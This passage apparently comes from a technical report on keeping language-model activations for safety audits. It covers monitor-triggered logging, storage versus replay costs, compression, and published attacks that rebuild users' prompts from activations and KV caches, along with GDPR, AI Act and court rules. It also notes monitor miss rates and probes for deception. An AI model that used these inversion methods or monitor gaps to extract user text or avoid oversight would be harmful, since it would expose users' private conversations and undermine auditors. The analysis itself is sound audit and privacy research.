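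Saving activations when a monitor fires reserves storage for the runs most likely to have problems. The operator can set a lower threshold for saving than for blocking, because a false alarm that only triggers saving just uses some disk space. But the monitor may fire at token 6,000, after the server has overwritten most of the earlier activations. The easiest solution is to replay the run immediately, while the server still has the same weights, software and tokens. This avoids keeping activations for every run, although it won't capture a hardware fault that doesn't recur.

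This policy saves nothing about attacks that a monitor misses. If Google's selected probe determined what to save, there would be no activations for 42.5% of the attacks disguised in stories. After an incident that no monitor detected, the auditor would again have to rely on replay.

### Why saving only flagged runs distorts later statistics

Suppose a model misleads its user in 1,000 out of a million runs, and a monitor flags 90% of these runs and 5% of the others. If the operator saves only the flagged runs, it keeps 900 misleading runs and 49,950 others. The share of misleading runs is then 1.8% among the saved runs, compared with 0.1% among all runs. The auditor could correct for this with the monitor's error rates, but can't calculate them from the saved runs, which don't include the 100 misleading runs that the monitor missed. METR had the same difficulty when OpenAI first gave it only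 transcripts picked for signs of the attack.

Saving only flagged runs can also create correlations that don't exist across all runs. Imagine a monitor that flags a run if it mentions dangerous chemicals or if the user asks for secrecy. Each happens in 10% of runs, independently of the other. Among the saved runs, users ask for secrecy in 10% of those that mention chemicals and in all of those that don't, because the monitor wouldn't otherwise have flagged them. An auditor might wrongly conclude that users who mention chemicals are less likely to ask for secrecy. The same could happen with two features inside the model, leading a researcher to believe that one suppresses the other.

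The usual remedy is to also save some unflagged runs at random, and to record each run's probability of being saved. An auditor then counts a run saved with probability p as 1/p runs. In the example, the operator might save every flagged run and 1% of the rest, so each saved unflagged run counts as 100. On average, the sample will include one of the 100 misleading runs that the monitor missed, which gives the correct total of 1,000. But any one sample might include none or three, which would give an estimate of 900 or 1,200.

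An operator can get a steadier estimate by saving more of the runs that came close to raising an alarm. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed runs are among the 50,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores. If the operator saves 20% of those 50,000, it will store 10,000 extra runs and keep about 16 of the missed runs instead of one. This requires a score for every run, including those that raised no alarm.

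The probabilities must also account for data that the server dropped. Under DMI-Lib's best-effort policy, most gaps will fall in busy periods, and an incident can make a server busy, as when hundreds of agents act at once. If the log doesn't record each gap, an auditor may treat the remaining data as a random sample when it mostly comes from quiet periods.

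## What does it cost to keep activations rather than recompute them?

Storage makes up most of the cost of keeping activations, since a good capture tool slows the server by only a few percent. The amount of storage is easy to work out:

bytes per token = layers × width × bytes per number

The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168, which is how many numbers the residual vector has. At two bytes per number, storing the vector takes 14,336 bytes per token for one layer and 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 MB, for all 61. The same token takes about four bytes as text. The newer Kimi K2.6 has the same dimensions, according to NVIDIA (2026), so these figures apply to it too.

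By this formula, one layer of activations for 3 billion tokens should take 43 TB. When Goodfire collected that much from Kimi K2 Thinking, the compressed data took up about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token. This 23% reduction is plausible without any loss of information, because the bf16 format uses eight of its 16 bits for a number's rough size. Most numbers in a vector are of similar size, so ordinary compression can shorten those bits. The remaining bits look almost random and hardly compress, so an operator would have to discard some information to reduce storage by much more than a quarter.

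The table scales up the uncompressed figures. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes and an exabyte (EB) a billion.

| Source of the tokens | Tokens | As text | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long agent run | 1 million | 4 MB | 14.3 GB | 874 GB |
| One eight-GPU machine for a day, at Goodfire's speed | 1.2 billion | 4.8 GB | 17.3 TB | 1.06 PB |
| Google's model APIs for a day | 46 trillion | 184 TB | 661 PB | 40 EB |

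The last row uses a figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said the company's APIs process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). It also assumes that Google's models have the dimensions of Kimi K2, because Google doesn't publish the real ones. If the count includes tokens read from a prompt cache, the servers compute fewer activations than the row's estimate. But the APIs carry only part of Google's traffic. In May, Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the total for all its products at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about four times the API traffic at the time. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cautions that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than how much people use the products, but computing effort is the more relevant measure for storage.

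Amazon's standard cloud storage costs $0.021 per gigabyte per month above 500 TB, according to Toor, an executive at the storage company Cloudian. At that rate, keeping 30 days of the API traffic would cost about $116,000 a month for the text, $416 million a month for one layer's activations, and $25 billion a month for all layers' activations. The cost for all layers is about 60% of the revenue of Google's parent company. Google would pay far less than Amazon's list price to use its own disks, but no plausible saving would make that affordable.

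### When storing is cheaper than replaying

Goodfire's dataset also lets us estimate the price of a replay. Collecting it took six hours on ten eight-GPU machines, or 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, this comes to $1,440, or $0.48 per million tokens. Keeping the 33 TB in standard storage costs about $750 a month, so storing the data for two months costs more than collecting it again.

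An auditor may never ask for the activations of a particular run, and then nobody has to pay for a replay. Storing is therefore cheaper only if:

price per byte × bytes × time kept < chance of an audit × price of a replay

The chance of an audit here means the chance that someone needs this run's activations at least once. Later reads don't require another replay, because the auditor can save the activations from the first one.

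Storage and processing costs both grow in proportion to the length of the run, so the length cancels out when comparing them. But a replay can also have a fixed cost. A server already has the weights loaded if the model is still in service, but if the operator has retired it, someone has to reserve a machine and load a terabyte of weights before processing the first token. Half an hour on an eight-GPU machine would add $12 at the assumed rate, much more than the processing cost for a single run.

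The table shows how likely an audit must be before storing a million-token run's activations for a year is cheaper than recomputing them. "Archive" is Amazon's Deep Archive, which cost $0.00099 per gigabyte per month in September 2026 and takes hours to retrieve data. The table leaves out Amazon's separate fees for requests and retrieval.

| What the operator stores | Cost for a year | Break-even chance, model in service | Break-even chance, model retired |
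|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, archive | $0.17 | 36% | 1.4% |
| One layer, standard storage | $3.96 | never cheaper | 32% |
| All layers, archive | $10.39 | never cheaper | 83% |
| All layers, standard storage | $241 | never cheaper | never cheaper |

"Never cheaper" means that a replay would cost less than storage even if an audit were certain. After about 17 hours, keeping activations from all layers in standard storage costs more than a replay.

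These figures depend on the assumed GPU price, and replaying long prompts may be slower than Goodfire's collection was, because attention needs more computation per token as the text gets longer. But audits are so rare that even large errors wouldn't change which option is cheaper. Anthropic's incidents, for example, involved six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or 0.004%. If runs were audited at that rate, storing one layer in the archive would cost over 300 times as much as replaying when necessary, even for a retired model.

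Random checks need few runs too. Guo, Qu and colleagues calculate how many in *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to check that a company runs the model it advertises. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the auditor's test recognises only 1% of the bad answers but never raises a false alarm. To catch the provider with 95% probability, the auditor needs

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

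The number doesn't grow with the provider's traffic. For a service with a billion requests a day, it amounts to three in a million.

The operator also has to pay to keep the weights. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K2's trillion parameters in an 8-bit format, so a copy takes up about a terabyte. All-layer activations for 1.1 million tokens, or roughly one long agent run, take up the same space. Storing a copy in the archive costs about $12 a year, so an operator that releases a new version every week would pay around $600 a year to store 52 of them. Storage costs are therefore no reason to delete old weights. Guarding the extra copies against theft and keeping old software working could each cost much more.

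### If a replay might fail

The rule assumes that a replay gives the same answer as stored activations would. If it might fail, the right-hand side has to include the value of the answer that the auditor would lose:

price per byte × bytes × time kept < p × [(1 − u) × R + u × V]

Here p is the chance of an audit, R is the price of a replay, u is the chance that auditors can't answer the question from a replay, and V is the value of the answer.

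Suppose an answer about a run involved in an incident is worth $100,000, and there is a 10% chance that the weights will be gone or inaccessible. If we take Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 as the chance of an audit, the right-hand side is about 43 cents per run. That is enough to justify keeping one layer of a million-token run in archive storage for a year, at 17 cents, but not all layers, at over $10. If the operator knows it will delete the weights (u = 1), the right-hand side rises to $4.26, which is just enough for one layer in standard storage. The $100,000 is a guess, and the right-hand side is proportional to it. For an ordinary customer conversation, both the value of an answer and the chance of an audit would usually be lower.

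An operator that knows in advance that a model's weights will be deleted can put off deciding which activations to save. It keeps the exact tokens of every run, and shortly before the deletion it replays the runs that seem most likely to matter and saves their activations. It then pays to store activations only for runs it has had time to examine. This doesn't work if the weights become unavailable suddenly, for example because of a court order or a security lockdown.

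Numerical drift is a much weaker reason to store activations. In Khatri's tests, 0.15% of probe verdicts changed between runs with matching tokens. Setting u to 0.15% and leaving the other figures unchanged gives less than a cent. If a run's monitor score is close to the threshold, u can be far higher.

### The same choice in 2018

Database researchers studied whether to store a model's intermediate results or re-run the model before large language models were in wide use. *MISTIQUE* (Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for developers who want to find out why a model makes mistakes. A developer might ask which images activate a particular neuron most strongly, then ask a dozen more questions about the same data. Re-running the model for each question is slow, but the intermediate results take up a lot of storage. For ten saved versions of the image classifier VGG16,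 the activations on 50,000 small images took up 350 GB, compared with 170 MB for the images themselves.

MISTIQUE estimates how long it would take to re-run the model up to the layer in question, and how long to read that layer from disk, and picks the faster option. To decide whether to store a layer in the first place, it calculates

γ = (re-run time − read time) × number of queries / storage used

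and stores the layer if γ, the seconds saved per gigabyte, is above a threshold that the developer sets. A layer starts out unsaved and gets stored once developers have asked for it often enough. In a test on models that predict errors in house price estimates, this reduced the time for one kind of query from 20 seconds to 1.7 after 15 queries.

For the last layer of VGG16, reading stored activations was 60 to 210 times faster than re-running the model. For the first layer, re-running was up to 2.5 times faster, because that layer's activations are the largest in the network and take only one step to compute. A language model's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so an early layer needs as much storage as a late one but less computation to recover. If an operator stores a layer only to save computing time, a late one is the better choice.

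An audit differs from this setting mainly in the number of queries. Replaying a million tokens at Goodfire's speed takes 71 seconds, while reading one layer's activations for them from a disk that delivers a gigabyte a second takes 14. Storing the layer therefore saves about four seconds per gigabyte each time someone uses it. Vartak and colleagues give an example threshold of 1,000 seconds per gigabyte, which this layer would reach after about 250 uses. A research group that trains many sparse autoencoders on the same data might use a layer that often, but almost no customer's conversation will be queried that many times.

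MISTIQUE also assumes that the developer still has the model and the input, so the only drawback of recomputing activations is the time it takes. It has no term for cases where the activations can no longer be recomputed.

*Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis (Technical Report)* (2020) answers developers' questions approximately from a sample of activations, and suggests that MISTIQUE could use the same technique. A sample would probably omit the one run that an auditor needs. Systems for language models, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, focus on getting activations out of a busy server, and storage speed is one of the limits they are designed for. At Goodfire's processing speed, a single machine would have to write 12 gigabytes a second to save every layer, compared with 0.2 gigabytes a second for one layer.

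### Making the activations smaller

An operator can also reduce the left-hand side of the rule by storing each activation in fewer bytes, but most ways of doing this limit what an auditor can later do with the activation.

The simplest way to reduce storage is to save activations at lower precision. MISTIQUE sorts an activation's values into 256 bins, with equal numbers of values in each, and stores only the eight-bit bin number for each value. Vartak and colleagues tested this binning with a measure of how similar a layer's activations are to the model's final output. The table compares binning with pooling, which replaces each two-by-two block of neighbouring values in an image layer with their average.

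| Layer of VGG16 | Full precision | 8-bit bins | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| 11 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.709 |
| 16 | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.746 |
| 19 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.809 |

The 8-bit version also found almost the same 50 nearest neighbours for an image as the full data did, while pooling usually found about 75% of them. With three bits, a heat map of average activations was visibly wrong. The 8-bit version took longer to save than the full data, however, because the system had to calculate the bins first. Running the model took 19 seconds without saving anything, 252 seconds when saving every layer at full precision, and 379 seconds with the 8-bit bins.

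These results concern averages and comparisons over many images in image classifiers, but an audit of a language model may depend on a single vector. If 7,168 numbers are sorted into 256 bins with the same number of values in each, the 28 largest share a bin and become indistinguishable, and those may be the ones that matter. Evenly spaced bins avoid this but are coarse when a few numbers are very large. If the largest number in a vector is ten times the typical one, rounding to 256 evenly spaced values introduces an error of about 2% of the vector's length. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in bf16 moved activations by 0.5–1.3%, so an operator who stores activations to avoid numerical drift could introduce a larger error by saving them in eight bits. Eight-bit storage also saves less space than it did in 2018, because MISTIQUE started from 32-bit numbers and language models already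 use 16 bits or fewer.

Sparse feature codes save much more space. If a sparse autoencoder describes an activation with 64 active features, and the operator stores a four-byte feature number and a two-byte strength for each, the code takes 384 bytes, compared with 14,336 for the full vector of one Kimi K2 layer. An auditor can turn the code back into an approximate activation if the operator has also kept the autoencoder. Whatever the autoencoder didn't learn to represent is lost, and a better autoencoder trained later can't recover it. For example, if no feature corresponds to the model suspecting that it is being tested, the code may contain no sign of that suspicion, even if a probe on the original vector would have found it. The operator can use two more bytes per code to store the size of the reconstruction error, so that an auditor knows how much is missing.

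A random projection doesn't depend on what anyone has learned about the model. The operator multiplies the activation by a fixed table of random numbers and gets, for example, 512 numbers in place of 7,168. These take up 1,024 bytes, and the operator can regenerate the table later from a seed. The projection approximately preserves distances between vectors, and an auditor can still use it to estimate the score of a probe that didn't exist when the activation was recorded. For an activation of length 100 and a probe of length 1, the estimate will typically be off by 100/√512, or about 4.4. That is accurate enough to tell a score of 30 from 0, but many probes are meant to detect much weaker signals. Projections are better suited to checking whether a replay matches the original, and fingerprints for that purpose can be even smaller.

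Saving the KV cache reduces storage by less. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache is a quarter the size of the residual stream at all layers. Kimi K2 uses a form of attention that caches a compressed vector, so its cache is smaller relative to its residual stream. With the cache and the weights, an auditor can start a replay in the middle of a run and keep the original rounding for everything before that point. The cache is least useful without the weights, because the auditor can't turn it into the residual vectors that most tools need. Saved activations would be most valuable in that case, since the auditor couldn't recompute them.

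De-duplication saves storage while losing almost no information. MISTIQUE stores identical columns of data only once, which reduced the storage for 50 versions of the house-price models from 67 GB to 611 MB. It saved little for an image classifier trained from scratch, but much more for VGG16, because the developers had frozen most of its layers, so those layers gave the same activations in every version. The closest equivalent for a language model is a system prompt shared by a million conversations. The operator needs to store the prompt's activations only once for each version of the model. The operator should match copies of the prompt by their tokens, because numerical drift could make MISTIQUE's exact comparison of activations miss duplicates.

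Before relying on any of these methods, an operator can measure the loss on its own model by compressing a sample of activations, running its existing probes on both versions, and counting how many classifications change. This doesn't test the probes that auditors will invent later, so it's worth keeping a small number of runs uncompressed.

### Keeping activations for a short time

The remaining way to lower the bill is to delete activations after a short, fixed period. The operator extends the period only for runs where a monitor raises an alarm, a customer complains or an incident comes to light. The table gives the cost for a million tokens.

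| What the operator keeps | Where and for how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens | Standard storage, one year | $0.001 |
| One layer | Standard storage, 7 days | $0.08 |
| One layer | Archive, 180 days | $0.09 |
| All layers | Standard storage, one day | $0.67 |
| All layers, after an extension | Archive, one year | $10.39 |

Amazon bills Deep Archive data for at least 180 days, even if the customer deletes it sooner, so the archive is a poor choice for data kept only two days. But the minimum charge about equals the price of eight days of standard storage, so an operator that wants to keep activations for more than eight days might as well archive them immediately and keep them for six months.

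A one-week retention period is probably too short. OpenAI discovered its models' part in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began, so with a seven-day limit the activations from the first two days would already have been deleted. Six months would have covered that case and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, which took about three months to discover.

The choice is much easier once an incident is known, because an audit is almost certain and there are few runs to cover. METR's largest collection contained 1,196 transcripts. If each was a million tokens long and the models were the size of Kimi K2, replaying all of them would take about $570 of GPU time. Keeping one layer of the resulting activations in the archive would cost about $200 a year, and keeping all layers would cost about $12,400 a year. Many of the transcripts were longer than a million tokens and OpenAI's models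 may be larger than Kimi K2, so the real figures could be several times higher. They would probably still be well below the $400,000 in model credits that the investigators used to read the text.

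## What do retained activations reveal about users, and on what terms may they be kept?

Someone with the right tools can turn many activations back into the text that produced them, a process called activation inversion. An operator that deletes a conversation but keeps its activations therefore often still has a recoverable copy of the conversation. Inversion matters most when activations outlast the text or pass to someone who never had it, such as a storage company or an outside auditor.

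Early work attacked text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a passage for use in search. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct a passage from its embedding. The attack embeds a guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess, repeating these steps to improve it. It recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but 8% of those of about 81. From clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 89% of full names, which were invented names that other researchers had substituted for the real ones.

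This attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but does need to be able to embed many texts of their own to use as training data. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require training a separate model for each embedding system, though it recovers the main content of a text and not always its exact words.

An embedding compresses a whole passage into one vector, which makes long passages hard to recover. An archive of activations can hold a vector for every token, so an attacker can try to recover the text one token at a time.

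### Guessing one token at a time

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. Suppose an attacker has the model's weights and the layer-20 vectors for "My favourite colour is". The first vector depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through the first 20 layers until one, "My", reproduces it. The attacker then tries candidates after "My" until one reproduces the second vector, and so on. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 512,000 trials, although there are about 2.7 × 10²⁰ possible four-token prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to pick likely candidates first, and in one test it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

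The attack relies on different prompts never producing the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this holds for standard models with probability one. For two different prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the final vector at the last token under weights θ, and take the squared distance:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The model is built from very smooth functions, so the difference between the two prompts' activations is also a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. This one isn't zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Training starts from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent doesn't move them into the thin set.

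The proof assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Even so, a comparison of the last-token vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, found no two alike in any model or layer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) objects that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because their components can map different inputs to the same output. It accepts that they are invertible when the inputs are restricted to real language, the case that matters for users.

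SIPIT recovered all of its 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in about 28 seconds each. It also recovered every ten-token prompt from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to four bits, in about nine minutes each. At that speed, recovering a million-token agent run would take one GPU nearly two years. The attacker also needs the vectors for every token. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but nobody has an efficient algorithm for it, so an archive that covers only a few moments around each tool call is harder to attack this way.

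### Attacks on caches and middle layers

Faster attacks exist for the KV cache. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) also guess tokens and check each guess against the cache, but they start with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability and accept the first candidate that matches much better than the rest of its batch. This took about two seconds per prompt for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

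They tested it on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, scoring the recovered text from 0 (no overlap with the original) to 1 (a perfect match). An attacker who had first measured how the cache responds to known prompts scored at least 0.97 on five models, using only one layer of the cache. Against a fine-tuned model, an attacker with only the public base model's weights scored 0.87 from the first layer, 0.12 from a middle layer and 0.48 from the last. The attack failed with the weights of an unrelated model. A cruder method, loading the stolen cache into the model and adding the instruction "Repeat the previous content", scored 0.42 on average.

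Activations from deep layers can retain enough detail to reconstruct most of a prompt. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B by adjusting an artificial input until its activations matched the stored ones. For a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, the recovered tokens matched the original with an F1 score of 87 out of 100. The errors were often near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

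Dong and colleagues also built an attack for someone without the model's weights, and give a dishonest safety auditor as the obvious example. The attacker runs their own texts through the model, collects the activations, and trains a second model to translate activations into text. An auditor with a tool for capturing activations would have everything needed to do this. With about 9,500 general training examples, the attack scored 91 on long mental-health posts processed by Llama 3.3 70B, but only 60 on coding prompts, which were less like the training examples.

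Companies that split a model across several machines face the same problem. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that one participant can recover a prompt from the activations another passes on. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) covers the case where an attacker can make few queries and has no related texts to train on.

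An attacker who wants only one fact about a user needs much less. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied models that replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each token updates. They took 0.15% of one model's state, reduced each number to an integer from 0 to 8, and trained simple classifiers to infer a private fact with four possible values. The classifiers were right for 69% of records in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. With only the 32 most useful numbers, accuracy was 75%. The people in these tests were synthetic and the prompts followed templates, so private facts might be harder to infer from real conversations.

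| What the attacker has | What else the attacker needs | What it recovered | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding of a short passage | Queries to the embedding model and training texts | 92% of 32-token passages, exactly | Morris and colleagues |
| One layer, every token | The weights and the layer number | Every 20-token prompt, exactly | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| A middle layer, every token | The weights and the layer number | A 4,112-token prompt, F1 of 87 | Dong and colleagues |
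| A middle layer, every token | Activations for its own texts, but no weights | Long health posts, F1 of 91 | Dong and colleagues |
| One layer of the KV cache | The weights and measurements on known prompts | Real conversations, almost exactly | Luo and colleagues |
| 0.15% of a recurrent state | Labelled examples from the same model | One private fact, 69–83% of the time | Fu and colleagues |

### Why compression and noise give little protection

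Identifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). One layer of Kimi K2 stores 114,688 bits per token, so an operator could discard almost all of them and still keep enough to identify the token.

Rounding the model's weights to eight or four bits barely affected the attack by Dong and colleagues. They did not test rounding the stored activations, but if eight-bit storage preserves enough for most probes, it probably preserves enough for inversion. The 512-number random projection described earlier approximately preserves distances, so an attacker who knows the random table can project every candidate's vector and compare it with the stored one. Keeping the table secret gives only temporary protection, because Luo and colleagues show that someone who can submit chosen prompts and see the results can work out a fixed secret transformation of this kind. Their defence,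 KV-Cloak, adds a fresh random shuffle to each block of the cache, which reduced reconstructions to noise and mostly added less than 1% to response times. The transformation is reversible, so anyone who holds the secrets can still recover the full data.

Adding noise can stop inversion but may also ruin the record. Morris and colleagues used Gaussian noise to cut their attack's score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. Dong and colleagues had less success with activations. Moderate noise in the model's input pushed the model's score on a general knowledge test below 40% but barely affected the attack. Stronger noise stopped the attack but left the model answering at random.

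In these tests, the system has to produce the user's answer from the noisy activations. An operator can instead add noise only to the stored copy, which leaves the answer unaffected but makes the copy less useful to auditors. A strong signal, such as the topic of a conversation, might still be detectable after enough noise to hide the wording, but a weak sign of deception at one token probably wouldn't be. The operator would have to test this with its own probes, and couldn't test it for probes that don't exist yet.

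A learned defence has the same limitation. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) trains representations to contain as little information about the prompt as possible while remaining useful for a chosen task, and reports up to 35% less attack success than existing defences. Auditors' questions are usually not chosen in advance, so the representations may lack the information needed to answer them.

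### Scores and metadata can be sensitive too

A probe score takes up only a few bytes, but it can label a person. If an operator runs a probe for signs of self-harm and saves each user's highest score, anyone who reads that file learns something about each user's health, even if the operator deleted every conversation. A wrong score may do more damage than a correct one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini sometimes raised false alarms on harmless security questions, so a file of its alarms would list some ordinary security researchers as possible attackers.

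A probe can also classify users by attributes they never stated. Fu and colleagues used a classifier to predict the ages of synthetic authors from the recurrent state left by their comments. The classifier had not seen these authors in training.

Saving a score for every token is riskier still. An attacker with the weights and the probe could guess a token, calculate the score it would produce, and compare it with the saved score. If numerical drift leaves about 100 distinguishable levels, each score could rule out up to 99% of the candidates, and the attacker could use the model's predictions to rank the rest. None of these papers tests such an attack. An operator can avoid the risk by keeping only the highest average for each run, but an auditor would learn less from it.

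Some inference metadata has similar problems. Fu and colleagues cite MoEcho, which reconstructed a mixture-of-experts model's output from the sequence of experts the model used. Fu and colleagues also inferred users' ages from the power consumption of a whole GPU, which many operators log. That attack required careful calibration and repeated requests to the victim's stored session, so an ordinary power log is a much smaller risk.

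### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. An operator with the weights and its own account records has such means. Its stored activations are therefore very likely to be personal data if they are linked to a known account or if the prompt named someone. Activations for "What is the capital of France?" with no link to an account probably aren't personal data, even though an attacker could recover the question.

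Whether retained activations count as personal data can depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the people concerned. A storage company that holds encrypted activations without the key might be able to rely on this ruling, but the operator couldn't.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states are the user's text in another form and should carry the same obligations. They contrast this with a 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerned training data and does not settle how the law treats what a model computes from a user's prompt.

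If activations are personal data, three rules in the GDPR limit how an operator may keep them:

- Data minimisation (Article 5) allows only what is necessary for the purpose. An operator that can replay a run from its tokens may struggle to justify storing the activations as well. The case is stronger if it is about to delete the weights.
- Storage limitation (also Article 5) prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. "Someone might investigate this one day" is a weak reason for keeping every conversation indefinitely.
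- The right to erasure (Article 17) lets people have their data deleted in many circumstances, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims.

To comply with an erasure request, an operator must find every vector that came from the person's conversations, which requires an index by user and conversation. Deletion is harder for a recurrent state that a service carries from one session to the next. A KV cache has separate entries for each token, but a recurrent state mixes the tokens together. Fu and colleagues found that private facts could still be inferred after the conversation had moved on to public topics, so the operator may have to delete the whole state.

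### What the AI Act requires operators to log

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some records to be kept. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Articles 19 and 26 both allow for other rules in EU or national law, particularly on data protection, so the six-month minimum doesn't simply override the GDPR.

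These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 12 doesn't mention activations, and a provider could probably satisfy it without saving any. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it runs on a large model. But if a provider of a high-risk system included activations in its automatic logs, the six-month minimum might apply to them.

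Much of what an accountability log must record isn't about users. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital group whose AI system drafts notes after doctors' appointments. The group later finds that some patients' follow-up care was delayed and wants to know whether the drafts contributed. It needs the model version, the prompt templates, the approvals, and how often doctors accepted drafts with little editing. It can keep these records for years at little risk to patients, and keep the notes for a much shorter time.

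### When a court orders the logs kept

A court can override an operator's deletion schedule. On May 13, 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, who thought deleted chats might contain evidence of infringement. OpenAI said the order exempted its business and education versions of ChatGPT and developers with zero-retention agreements.

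The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs stopped on September 26, 2025. It still had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep saving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

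The preservation order concerned output logs and did not mention activations. But US discovery rules cover data stored in any medium from which a party can obtain information, so stored activations would be hard to exclude. A court might also require an operator to start recording them. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a magistrate judge ruled that data kept only briefly in a web server's memory counted as stored information and ordered the site to preserve it. The judge limited the ruling to the facts of that case, which involved small text records. An operator facing the same demand for activations could argue that the cost was disproportionate.

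An operator that keeps activations for safety audits should expect that parties to unrelated lawsuits may ask for them. Promising users that only auditors will have access can't prevent such requests.

### What developers promise

The large developers' published terms mainly cover inputs, outputs and safety scores. OpenAI keeps developers' logs for up to 30 days by default, as described earlier. In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API set a 55-day retention period for abuse monitoring. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and otherwise for 30 days after deletion.

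Zero retention, which developers offer to approved business customers, generally means that the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. It doesn't always cover scores. For example, Anthropic's 2025 terms let the company keep safety classifier results even for zero-retention customers. Under its Slack policy, the company also keeps scores longer than the text they describe. Of the published terms described so far, only those for prompt caching cover internal tensors.

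A provider that kept activations from zero-retention customers' runs would break the spirit of the agreement, and possibly its wording, because it could recover the prompts from the activations. Without stored prompts, it also can't replay these runs, so they are the ones an auditor is least able to investigate.

### Giving an auditor access without giving away the text

Encryption protects stored activations without changing them. Luo and colleagues reject it for a working KV cache because the delay would be too great, but an archive has no user waiting, and an ordinary processor core can encrypt more than a gigabyte a second. The operator can also split the key K so that no single party can read the archive. It generates a random number A as long as the key and calculates

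B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The operator keeps A and an outside body keeps B. Either share alone looks random, but A ⊕ B gives back K. An auditor who obtains both shares can use any method on the full data, and loses only the time needed to get two organisations to agree.

However, the operator can block an investigation by losing its share of the key. A scheme that needs only two of three shares, whichever two they are, avoids this if outside bodies hold two of them. Giving each conversation its own key also makes erasure easy, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, even those in a log that doesn't allow deletion.

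The operator can also keep the data on its own machines and run the auditor's tools there. The auditor submits a probe, which runs in a closed environment, and only the results leave. METR's investigators worked in a similar way at OpenAI's offices. Someone has to check the results before release, which is difficult when a tool describes activations in words, because a good description may repeat what the user wrote. Other researchers can't verify the findings without the same access, and the operator controls how long the auditor has access.

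Aggregate statistics expose much less. In *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, a post on the vLLM project's forum, ManikandanB asked for a way to collect running maximums, averages and histograms of activations from live customer traffic, in order to compress a model accurately rather than audit it. Another user suggested logging the output tokens and recomputing the activations later, but ManikandanB's organisation wasn't permitted to keep prompts, completions or customer data. According to an automatic reply, vLLM seemed to have no built-in option for collecting these statistics.

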